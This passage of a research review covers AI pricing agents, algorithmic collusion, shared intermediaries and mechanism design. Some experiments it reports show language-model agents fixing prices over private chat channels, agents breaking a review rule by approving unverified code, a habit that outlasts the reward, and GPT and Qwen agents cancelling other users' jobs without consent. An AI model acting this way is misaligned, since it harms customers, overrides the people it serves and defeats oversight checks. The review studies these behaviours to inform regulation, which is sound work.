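Other experiments have found that high prices depend on which rivals an agent faces. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied one feature of the market at a time, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

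| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **Two short-sighted agents** | About 0% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **One with more market data than the other** | 7% |
| **One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning** | 8% |
| **One larger model, one smaller** | 21% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
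| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

Under the formula above, thousands of patient sellers could collude, but in this experiment five were too many. Differences in patience and information also lowered prices, as the theory predicts, because a short-sighted seller has more reason to undercut and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut. A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

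Telling agents to be patient doesn't always work. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues instead gave a more direct instruction by telling agents how far ahead to maximise profit.

The way a firm connects a model to its market can matter even more. Bichler and colleagues studied winner-takes-all markets like the one in the formula. Agents that saw all recent prices and set a new one every period kept prices high when they faced each other. Other agents saw only a summary of past results and chose the probabilities with which they would charge each possible price over the next 25 periods. Their prices moved towards the competitive level. In some markets with two different kinds of agent, one set a high price, the other stayed just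 below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win back sales. A regulator that examined only the model and the prompt would miss part of what determines the price.

### Learning that stops too early

Sellers may also charge high prices because their agents never discover that undercutting is more profitable. Suppose two identical algorithms always try the same price at the same time, and sellers with equal prices split the market. If both charge 10, each earns 5, and if both charge 9, each earns 4.5. Neither learns that it would earn 9 by charging 9 while the other charges 10, so both stay at 10. Algorithms that explore too little can get stuck at high prices in a similar way, even if they have too little memory to punish a rival for undercutting.

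Most standard learning algorithms avoid this trap if they have enough time. Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of seven algorithms for 10 million periods, and prices ended close to the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. The clearest exception was UCB, a rule that adds a larger bonus to an option's estimated value the less the option has been tried. When two UCB sellers faced each other, the price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed.

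Algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 periods to converge, which is more than a year if prices change every minute. Pairs in which each algorithm used its rival's price to calculate what its other possible prices would have earned needed fewer than 10,000 periods.

Prices are guaranteed to be competitive if both sellers' algorithms have no swap regret. An algorithm has no swap regret if it could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another every time it used that price. The highest price that either seller still charges can make a sale only when both charge it, and they then split the market. A slightly lower price would have won the whole market in those periods, so an algorithm with no swap regret stops charging the highest price. The same argument then applies to the next highest price, and so on down to about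 cost.

### Commitment without threats

A player who moves second in the Prisoner's Dilemma can secure cooperation by committing to copy the first. Price-matching software works as a similar commitment. Suppose two sellers with no costs split 100 customers evenly, and each customer will pay up to $10. If one seller automatically matches the other's price, the other earns $500 by charging $10 and only $450 by charging $9, so both charge $10. Schwartz (2026) calls such algorithms "gullible" and argues that they can reliably collude by accident.

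*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even if neither algorithm contains a threat to punish a rival's price cut. In its model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, like the learning agents that Kolumbus and Nisan study, and the other chooses prices knowing that the first will adapt.

For example, suppose costs are zero and customers will pay up to $100. The second seller charges $100 half the time and $49 otherwise, whatever its rival does. The learning algorithm would always make the sale at $48, but it earns more by charging $99, which sells half the time and brings in $49.50 on average, so it learns to charge $99. The second seller makes a sale whenever it charges $49, so it earns $24.50 on average. Customers pay an average of $74, although competition would have driven the price close to zero.

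The second seller could earn more by drawing from a wider range of prices. Suppose its chance of charging at least p is 37/p for any p between $37 and $100, so it charges $100 with probability 0.37. A slight adjustment makes the highest price the most profitable one for the learning algorithm, and each seller then earns about $37 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if the learning algorithm has no swap regret, such a pair can be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither principal would gain by changing its algorithm. The second seller could undercut $99 in any one period, but if it did so regularly, the learning algorithm would learn to charge less.

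The same lottery shows why prices can be high even when sellers have no regret in the ordinary sense. If both sellers always charged the same randomly drawn price, each would again earn about $37 on average, and no single fixed price would have earned either seller more.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) therefore proposes that regulators audit sellers for swap regret, which it calls calibrated regret. The seller that alternates between $100 and $49 would fail the audit, because it could have earned $98 per period against a rival that charged $99. But this calculation assumes the rival would have kept charging $99, so a seller can fail simply because it foresaw how its rival would react.

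### A shared supplier or model

Competitors may also buy their pricing from the same supplier. A supplier that collects data from all its clients can help them notice price cuts sooner, which makes collusion easier to sustain. Keppo and colleagues say the US Justice Department targeted this kind of information sharing in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Their own experiment supports the idea that shared data helps collusion, since prices were closer to the competitive level when one seller had less data.

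A supplier can also recommend high prices to competing clients without passing data between them. Because the supplier advises more than one competitor, this meets the condition that Shaki and colleagues identified for shared guidance to change the equilibria of a single encounter. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that warns companies not to adopt pricing software on the understanding that rivals will use it too.

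Sellers that use the same general-purpose model may not know that they share it. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it replied that it would not. Several sellers could rely on such an answer in good faith and still end up with high prices.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of a software project the same name. But acting alike doesn't always help agents cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

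### When selling agents can talk

In an experiment from the same August 2026 report, three to eight agents competed on price. Each had a wholesale cost of 10 and had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

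Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without the channel, by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public board. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because identical sellers would also charge the same price under perfect competition, and the report does not give how far above 10 the prices were.

Trading agents have behaved similarly in simulated auctions. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, sellers were told to maximise their profits and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer repeatedly used it to form cartels. One seller proposed that they all ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price.

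These agents made explicit agreements, which are easier to detect than coordination through prices. Closing their communication channel might not lower prices if the agents have already learned to cooperate.

### Misconduct that outlasts its reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether joint misconduct continues after its original cause disappears. The misconduct was breaking a review rule, not fixing prices. Two agents each checked a different piece of code for bugs, then decided whether to approve the other's checking. They were allowed to approve it only after reading a complete log of the other's work. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents could exchange only 200 characters at a time, so the rule required them to reject everything. However, they earned points for correct verdicts, and approving the work was usually correct. New agents followed the rule,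 but many pairs eventually began approving work based on short summaries.

Cahyono saved 45 of these histories after the second time both agents approved each other's work, then resumed each one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents broke the rule in the next few rounds.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
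| **Reward stops, agents not told** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, agents told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Reward continues, unexplained penalty** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **Reward continues, penalty and audit message** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Reward continues, one agent replaced** | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| **Reward stops, one agent replaced** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Reward stops, both memories wiped** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

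The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading because, although the newcomer always followed the rule when there was no reward, the agent that stayed still approved unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. If the reward continued, joint misconduct often returned. With GPT-6-Luna, it returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. By contrast, Q-learning agents stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the partner it trained with.

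Deleting only the agents' past messages to each other from their memory ended the misconduct with GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% with Gemini and had no effect with DeepSeek.

Removing the cause, by letting the agents send complete logs, worked best. When Cahyono planted faulty work under this condition, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek approved none of it, and Gemini approved 2 of 45 pieces. The agents had learned to accept weak evidence but had not formed a pact to approve bad work. Their behaviour also differs from a repeated-game equilibrium, in which players have no reason to keep cooperating once future rewards stop.

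It is therefore unclear whether price collusion would be as persistent. Cahyono also tried two market games, but new agents did not reliably start with competitive prices, so it was impossible to tell whether high prices persisted because of earlier collusion.

### From the laboratory to real markets

Sceptics can point out that experiments often use a few similar agents in a simple market that never changes, while real sellers use different software, see different data and face new competitors. Keppo and colleagues found that several of these differences push prices down. But Fish and colleagues still found high prices when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two sellers used different prompts. In that last case, the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more than its rival, so sellers may have a reason to choose less cooperative agents.

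The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that pricing software raised margins only if all the local competitors had adopted it. If the software had just predicted demand better, a station should have gained by adopting it alone. The pattern instead fits the experiments in which collusion weakened when different kinds of agent met. But the software was not based on language models, and the researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in their pricing.

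Evidence from the wider economy is harder to interpret. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. AI could cause this by enabling collusion or by helping a firm charge more to customers who are willing to pay more.

Companies have begun to use language models for pricing. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. In early 2026, Keppo and colleagues considered such uses too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The existing evidence is most concerning for markets with few sellers that use similar agents and can see one another's prices, but it does not support a general prediction that AI pricing will lead to collusion.

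### Which high prices count as collusion

Even if AI agents raise prices, people disagree about whether to call it collusion. Courts have interpreted the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, as requiring an agreement between competitors. Many economists require a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes high prices worthwhile for each firm. Abada, Harrington and colleagues (2024) define algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. The table applies these tests to the cases above.

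| Cause of high prices | Agreement between firms? | Rewards and punishments? | Learned without human design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learned punishment** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Learning that stops too early** | No | No | Yes |
| **Price-matching software** | No | Arguably, since it answers every cut | No |
| **Fixed lottery against a learning rival** | No | No | Only if an algorithm found the lottery |
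| **Shared supplier** | Only if the clients agreed to coordinate | Depends on the software | Depends on the software |
| **Price fixing in a chat between agents** | Unclear, since only the agents agreed | Not necessarily | Yes, if nobody told them to do it |

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think their result is a reason to include strategies without threats in the definition of collusion. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers regardless of the reasoning behind them, and that nobody can verify how a language model reasons. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but they also consider high prices a concern for competition authorities.

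A test based only on prices would cover every case in the table, but it would also penalise sellers whose software had just learned badly. Regulators would also have to estimate the competitive price, which is easy in a simulation but difficult in a market where costs and demand keep changing. A test based on agreement avoids these problems but misses most of the cases. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, said in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out".

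Market designers can sometimes prevent collusion by choosing rules under which agents cannot coordinate. Where that isn't possible, regulators can still hold firms responsible for understanding their software. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that a company does not have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

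## One intermediary acting for several parties

Sellers don't have to learn to coordinate if they let the same party set all their prices. An intermediary is one party that several players authorise to choose their actions, such as a bidding platform with two clients in the same auction or a navigation app that routes many of the cars on a road. An intermediary can pick any combination of actions for its clients, or draw one at random, so it can coordinate them in ways that separate agents cannot. But each client can refuse and play for itself, so what the intermediary can achieve depends on what happens to a client that refuses.

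### What happens to a player that refuses

Suppose the intermediary draws a combination of actions a with probability μ(a). Player i's payoff is uᵢ(a), and a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) compares three possible conditions on μ.

| Condition | When the player can refuse | What the others then do | Requirement for every player i |
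|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlated equilibrium** | After seeing its own recommended action aᵢ | Follow their recommendations | Σ μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ, summing over a₋ᵢ |
| **Coarse correlated equilibrium** | Only before seeing it | Act as they would have anyway | Σ μ(a)uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ μ(a)uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every fixed action bᵢ |
| **Individually rational correlated profile** | Only before seeing it | Punish the player as harshly as they can | Σ μ(a)uᵢ(a) ≥ player i's security level |

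Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. For example, in the demand game, where two agents each demand 60 or 40 out of 100, an intermediary could toss a coin to decide which agent to tell to demand 60 and which to tell to demand 40. An agent told to demand 40 knows that the other will demand 60, so it would get nothing by disobeying, and an agent told to demand 60 would lose 20 by demanding 40 instead. The agents never both demand 60, and each gets 50 on average, compared with 40 in the mixed equilibrium.

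Each condition in the table is easier to meet than the one above it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and every coarse correlated equilibrium is individually rational. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, independently and with equal probabilities. Suppose instead that the intermediary always recommends the same action to both players, picked at random with equal probabilities. A player who saw the recommendation "rock" would switch to paper, so this is not a correlated equilibrium. But it is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who must decide whether to refuse before seeing the recommendation can't average more than 0 with any fixed action, and following the recommendation also gives 0.

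Suppose instead that the intermediary tosses a coin to decide which player plays rock and which plays paper. Each player still gets 0 on average, but a player who refused and always played paper would win half the time and tie the other half. Only the threat of punishment can keep the players from refusing, so this plan is individually rational but not a coarse correlated equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. If the intermediary makes a player cooperate with probability q, the player therefore gains q on average by refusing and defecting, unless the intermediary reacts. Without such a reaction, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium and the only coarse correlated equilibrium. But if the intermediary can punish a refusal, it only has to give each player at least 0, the payoff from mutual defection.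 It can then arrange mutual cooperation, or a much less equal outcome in which the first player cooperates alone three quarters of the time and the second cooperates alone the rest of the time, which gives them averages of 0 and 2.

These conditions also describe the long-run play of learning agents. Play among agents with no regret in the ordinary sense converges to coarse correlated equilibria, and play among agents with no swap regret converges to correlated equilibria. The earlier lottery, in which two sellers always charge the same randomly drawn price, is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is why ordinary regret did not rule it out.

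Giving each language-model agent a different private number can help a group coordinate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with the same information each requested a resource, and a group could complete at most eight jobs. With OpenAI's Sol, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average without a number, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number and 7.25 when each saw a different one. The most popular resource received almost the same share of requests in the last two cases, so the different numbers helped by making agents in the same group choose differently. They had no effect on Haiku, which made the same choice every time.

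### Giving an intermediary the right to play

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied a reliable intermediary, which they call a mediator, that asks players for the right to play on their behalf but cannot force them to grant it. A rule fixed in advance specifies what the mediator will do for every group of players that might authorise it. In a mediated equilibrium, no player gains by refusing when everyone else authorises the mediator.

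A mediator can give each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma a third option, which is to authorise the mediator to play for them. If both players authorise it, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Authorise** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

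Authorising the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also authorises it. The players no longer have to read each other's code to cooperate. They only have to know the mediator's rule and trust the mediator to follow it, and attestation could help to prove that it does.

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in outcomes that no group of players would want to leave together. Mutual cooperation is such an outcome here, because no other outcome gives both players more than 2. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found a class of mediators that can achieve fair and efficient outcomes of this kind when players choose routes.

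According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz also proved that every symmetric game has a mediator that can make the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside self-interested agents to see whether it could learn to do this. When they trained it only to maximise its clients' total payoff, agents sometimes refused to use it, either because its aims differed from theirs or because they could exploit the clients who stayed. Training it to take each client's incentives into account fixed this.

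*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested mediation with six language models in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent proposed a rule for the mediator, the agents voted, and then each decided whether to authorise the mediator to act under the winning rule. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.70 with a mediator. They averaged 0.80 with binding contracts that included payments between players, and 0.59 when the game was repeated.

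Scores with a mediator varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.24, partly because it often failed to authorise a mediator that would have helped it. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which successful models became more common, the score rose to 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to authorise.

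### Games in which even a strong intermediary changes nothing

An intermediary that can bring about cooperation can also bring about outcomes that a regulator wants to prevent. It can always hold a player down to that player's security level, because it controls all the others at once. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg therefore ask which games have only one individually rational correlated profile. In such a game, the outcome doesn't depend on the intermediary's goals or on how harshly it can punish.

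Their answer is based on what they call enforcement games. A game is an enforcement game if one combination of actions, a*, meets three requirements:

- Every player gets 0 at a*.
- A player who plays its part in a* gets at least 0, whatever the others do.
- At every other combination, the players' payoffs add up to less than 0.

In the following example, a* is for both players to comply.

| | Comply | Depart |
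|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 0, 0 | 1, −2 |
| **Depart** | −2, 1 | 2, −3 |

A player who complies gets 0 or 1, and the total is −1 in every cell except the first. But complying is not dominant for the row player, because if the column player departed, the row player would get 2 by departing and 1 by complying.

The proof that the intermediary can achieve nothing except a* is short.

1. A player who departs from a* alone gets less than 0, because the others get at least 0 and the total is negative. Its security level is therefore exactly 0. Since a* gives every player 0, it is individually rational.
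2. Now take any plan that gives some probability to another combination. The players' total is then negative on average.
3. At least one player must therefore get less than 0 on average.
4. That player could guarantee itself at least 0 by refusing and complying, so the plan is not individually rational.

Suppose the intermediary wants the row player to depart every time. It could have the column player depart half the time, which would give the row player an average payoff of 0, but the column player would average −1 and refuse.

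Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also prove the converse. If a game has only one individually rational correlated profile, multiplying each player's payoffs by a suitable positive number and adding a constant turns it into an enforcement game. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not qualify, even though defecting is dominant, because mutual cooperation raises the total payoff from 0 to 4.

Stopping an intermediary from organising violations can take a much smaller penalty than making compliance dominant. In one of their examples, two drivers can each pay for parking or risk a fine at any of several locations on a circular road. An inspector starts at a random location and fines the first offender she reaches, and the other drives away. Suppose parking costs $5, the fine is $15 and there are ten locations. A driver who parks illegally just after another offender on the inspector's route has only a 1 in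 10 chance of being fined, so breaking the rule costs $1.50 on average. The fine would have to exceed $50 to make paying dominant, meaning better for each driver whatever the other does. But any fine above $10 would stop an intermediary from getting both drivers to park illegally, because together they would lose more than the $10 they save, so at least one of them would do better by paying.

The same reasoning gives the fine needed to break up a cartel. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are two sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high, and a regulator fines each seller f for a high price. The sellers' total payoff is 4 − 2f if both prices are high and 2 − f if only one is. Both totals are negative only if f is above 2, so the fines must take away the whole gain from collusion. With a fine of 1.5, an intermediary that can punish could still offer each seller 0.5. If the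 regulator catches only a quarter of high prices, the fine must be above 8.

### When the intermediary cannot punish

Against a weaker intermediary, the two sellers would need no fine at all, since each would refuse and undercut the other. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a* is the only coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if there are positive weights γᵢ for which

Σᵢ γᵢ[uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ)] < 0

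at every other combination a. The expression in brackets is what player i gains by following the plan instead of playing its part in a*. If the weighted total is always negative, at least one player prefers to refuse any plan other than a*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gain is −1 for a player who cooperates and 0 for one who defects, so mutual defection passes the test.

Subtracting uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) from each player's payoffs turns any game that passes into an enforcement game, apart from the scale of the payoffs. The amount subtracted depends only on what the others do, so it doesn't affect what a player gains by changing its own action. It can change the player's security level, however, and with it the power of an intermediary that punishes. (A unique coarse correlated equilibrium can also be random, but only if exactly two players randomise, each between two actions, as in matching pennies.)

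Contests are a less obvious application. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 1, and a firm that spends a₁ while its rival spends a₂ gets the share a₁/(a₁ + a₂). In equilibrium each spends 1/4 and earns 1/4. They would both gain by spending less, so an intermediary might have each spend 0.1 and earn 0.4. But a firm that refused and spent 0.25 would win 71% of the prize and earn 0.46. With equal weights, the expression above becomes

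(3/4 − a₁ − 1/(1 + 4a₁)) + (3/4 − a₂ − 1/(1 + 4a₂)).

Each bracket is 0 when the firm spends 1/4 and negative otherwise, so the intermediary cannot sustain any other plan. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg extend this to every two-player contest that always awards the whole prize and has a strict pure equilibrium, one where each player would lose by changing its effort. The players can differ in their costs and how much they value the prize. With three or more players, such an equilibrium does not always rule out other plans.

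An intermediary that can punish refusal would succeed. If one firm refused, the intermediary could have the other spend 1, leaving the refusing firm nothing to gain by competing. Carrying out this threat would cost the loyal client the whole value of the prize, so a human manager might back down, but software can follow the rule anyway.

### Mediating the choice of agent

An intermediary can also act earlier, when principals choose which agents to send. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) models this as an agent-choice game. Each principal i chooses from a set of agents Aᵢ, which can differ in their models, prompts, tools or training. The payoff uᵢ(a) is what principal i expects to get when the chosen agents a interact, minus the cost of its own agent.

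In the paper's example, two principals negotiate a contract through agents. Each principal can choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second principal can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool slightly increases the total value the parties divide, but it costs money and shifts bargaining power to the second principal. Each cell lists the first principal's payoff first.

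| Second principal's choice | First principal chooses strong | First principal chooses cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Strong with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Cheap with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first principal's dominant choice is the cheap model, and the second's is the cheap model with the tool, so each gets 3.90. Both would do better if they both used strong models without the tool. If a platform bans the tool, both choose cheap models and their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. But the second principal's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would not agree to the ban without compensation.

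Promises of payment can work without a ban, and the platform may never have to pay. Suppose two principals must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. They get 5 and 3 if both choose language, 3 and 5 if both choose the structured format, and −2 each if they differ. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any principal that chooses language while the other does not. Language is then the dominant choice for both, so neither collects the bonus. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) explains that Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that suitable promises can make the strategies in any pure Nash equilibrium dominant without the promised payments being made. The principals must believe that the platform could pay.

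Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied their proposal to results from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models bargain by alternating offers. They used the average payoffs for every pairing of 13 models as the payoffs of a game in which two principals each choose a model as their agent. In the game's only equilibrium, one principal chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their payoffs total about 0.073.

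Restricting both principals to Google's Gemini models raised the total by 11%, but only after the researchers removed one old Gemini model. Leaving that model available created a second equilibrium that was worse than no restriction. A more flexible scheme recommended a pair of models drawn at random from a chosen distribution and offered vouchers to principals that followed the recommendation. This raised the total by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

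These gains were calculated from a payoff table, not observed among principals who faced a mediator. The models are also old. A platform would need to know the table well, because leaving one wrong model in the catalogue was enough to reverse the benefit.

### One shared agent or several separate ones

People who share a resource could all use the same agent instead of each sending their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios. These involved researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers who needed to merge their code before a deadline, and urgent patients who needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment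 in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who lost theirs.

| | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Code deadline** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The separate agents could message one another. Without messages, they achieved only 7% and 2% of the possible value in the computing task. But in the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

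In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A shared agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents did. With separate agents, the request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

Most of these failures were not strategic. As the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. But GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a better group result may come from overriding some members.

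Separate agents can also catch up with a shared agent. In the computing task, teams of four and eight outperformed the shared agent when they were given a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first, but teams of sixteen did not. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the separate agents' success rates to 95% and 92%, above those of a shared agent without the instructions. For group orders, when Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply ran them again.

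Users in the experiment could not refuse the shared agent, and the experiment measured the group's results. A user whose jobs came last might have preferred a separate agent. The users also described their needs honestly. If everyone knew that the shared agent served the most urgent request first, they would have a reason to exaggerate their urgency, and the agent would need rules that make honesty worthwhile.

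### Whom the intermediary serves

The case for a shared intermediary is strongest when its clients' main problem is coordination and nobody else is affected. But the rule that lets two players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma would also let two sellers run a cartel without meeting repeatedly, talking or reading each other's code. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support such collusion. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest counting affected outsiders as players, so that harm to them lowers the total the mediator is trying to raise. That helps only if the mediator has that goal, whereas Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg's approach works whatever the mediator's goal.

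An intermediary can also exploit its own clients. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could charge each player a fee of just under 2 for cooperation, and both would still authorise it and be no worse off than without it. In the contest, clients can end up worse off. Suppose the intermediary has each firm spend 0.1 and charges each a fee of 0.3. Each firm is left with 0.1, less than the 0.25 it would earn if neither used the intermediary. But if only one firm refuses, it gets nothing, because the intermediary will spend 1 on behalf of the one that authorised it. Both firms can therefore authorise the intermediary in equilibrium even though this leaves them worse off, so voluntary use does not prove that an intermediary benefits its clients.

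Limiting the power to punish would prevent this. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator to which each player submits an action and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator chooses the actions that give its clients the highest total payoff without leaving any worse off. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit "defect" and give permission, it switches both to cooperation. If only one gives permission, that player still defects, so neither gains by refusing. Such a mediator could still help a cartel, since it considers only its clients' payoffs.

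Clients could also choose the rule themselves, as they did in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, or switch to a competing intermediary. Both are harder when a few platforms dominate a market. For example, a platform that sells its own models could profit from Madmon and Tennenholtz's restriction to one family of models, whether or not the restriction helped the principals.

Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation is not always necessary and that intervention can do more harm than good, for instance by discouraging innovation. They want researchers to work out how to recognise when mediation is needed. Paliskara and colleagues' results suggest trying smaller changes first, since adding a leader, clearer instructions or a check for unread messages often helped as much as handing every decision to one agent.

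## Auctions and market rules when the bidders are agents

An intermediary acts within the rules of a game, but a platform or regulator can often change them. A mechanism is a set of rules that specifies which messages, such as bids, participants can send, and how those messages together determine what each participant gets and pays. A mechanism designer starts with a desired outcome, such as selling an item to whoever values it most, and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will produce it.

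A mechanism is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to report their private information honestly. If honesty is also a dominant strategy, the mechanism is strategy-proof.

The revelation principle states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism with the same outcomes, in which participants are asked for their private information and reporting it truthfully is an equilibrium. Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. The designer could instead ask both bidders for their values and submit half of each reported value as a bid. If a bidder with a value of 10 could gain by reporting 8, it could also have gained in the original auction by bidding 4 instead of 5, so the original bids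 would not have been an equilibrium. A designer can therefore consider only incentive-compatible mechanisms, which is how Myerson and Satterthwaite could prove a result about every set of trading rules.

### Why honest bidding is dominant in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Alice values an item at 10 and Bob values it at 7. If both bid their true values, Alice wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The table shows what Alice would gain from three possible bids.

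| Bob's bid | Alice bids 8 | Alice bids 10 | Alice bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **9** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **11** | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Alice's bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. Bidding less than 10 can only make her miss a chance to buy for less than her value, and bidding more can only make her win at a price above it. Bob can't gain by changing his bid either, because he could win only by bidding above 10, and would then lose 3.

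The argument makes several assumptions about each bidder:

- It knows what the item is worth to it.
- It recognises that honest bidding is best.
- Its bids do not affect how others will bid later.
- It uses one name and acts independently of the other bidders.
- It deals with one seller, whose rules do not depend on which agents are available.

### Do language models bid honestly?

Recent models usually recognise the dominant strategy, while older ones often miss it. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people in published experiments. The table shows the average gap between bids and the theoretical prediction, as a percentage of the average predicted bid.

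| Bidder | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0.2% | 0.1% |
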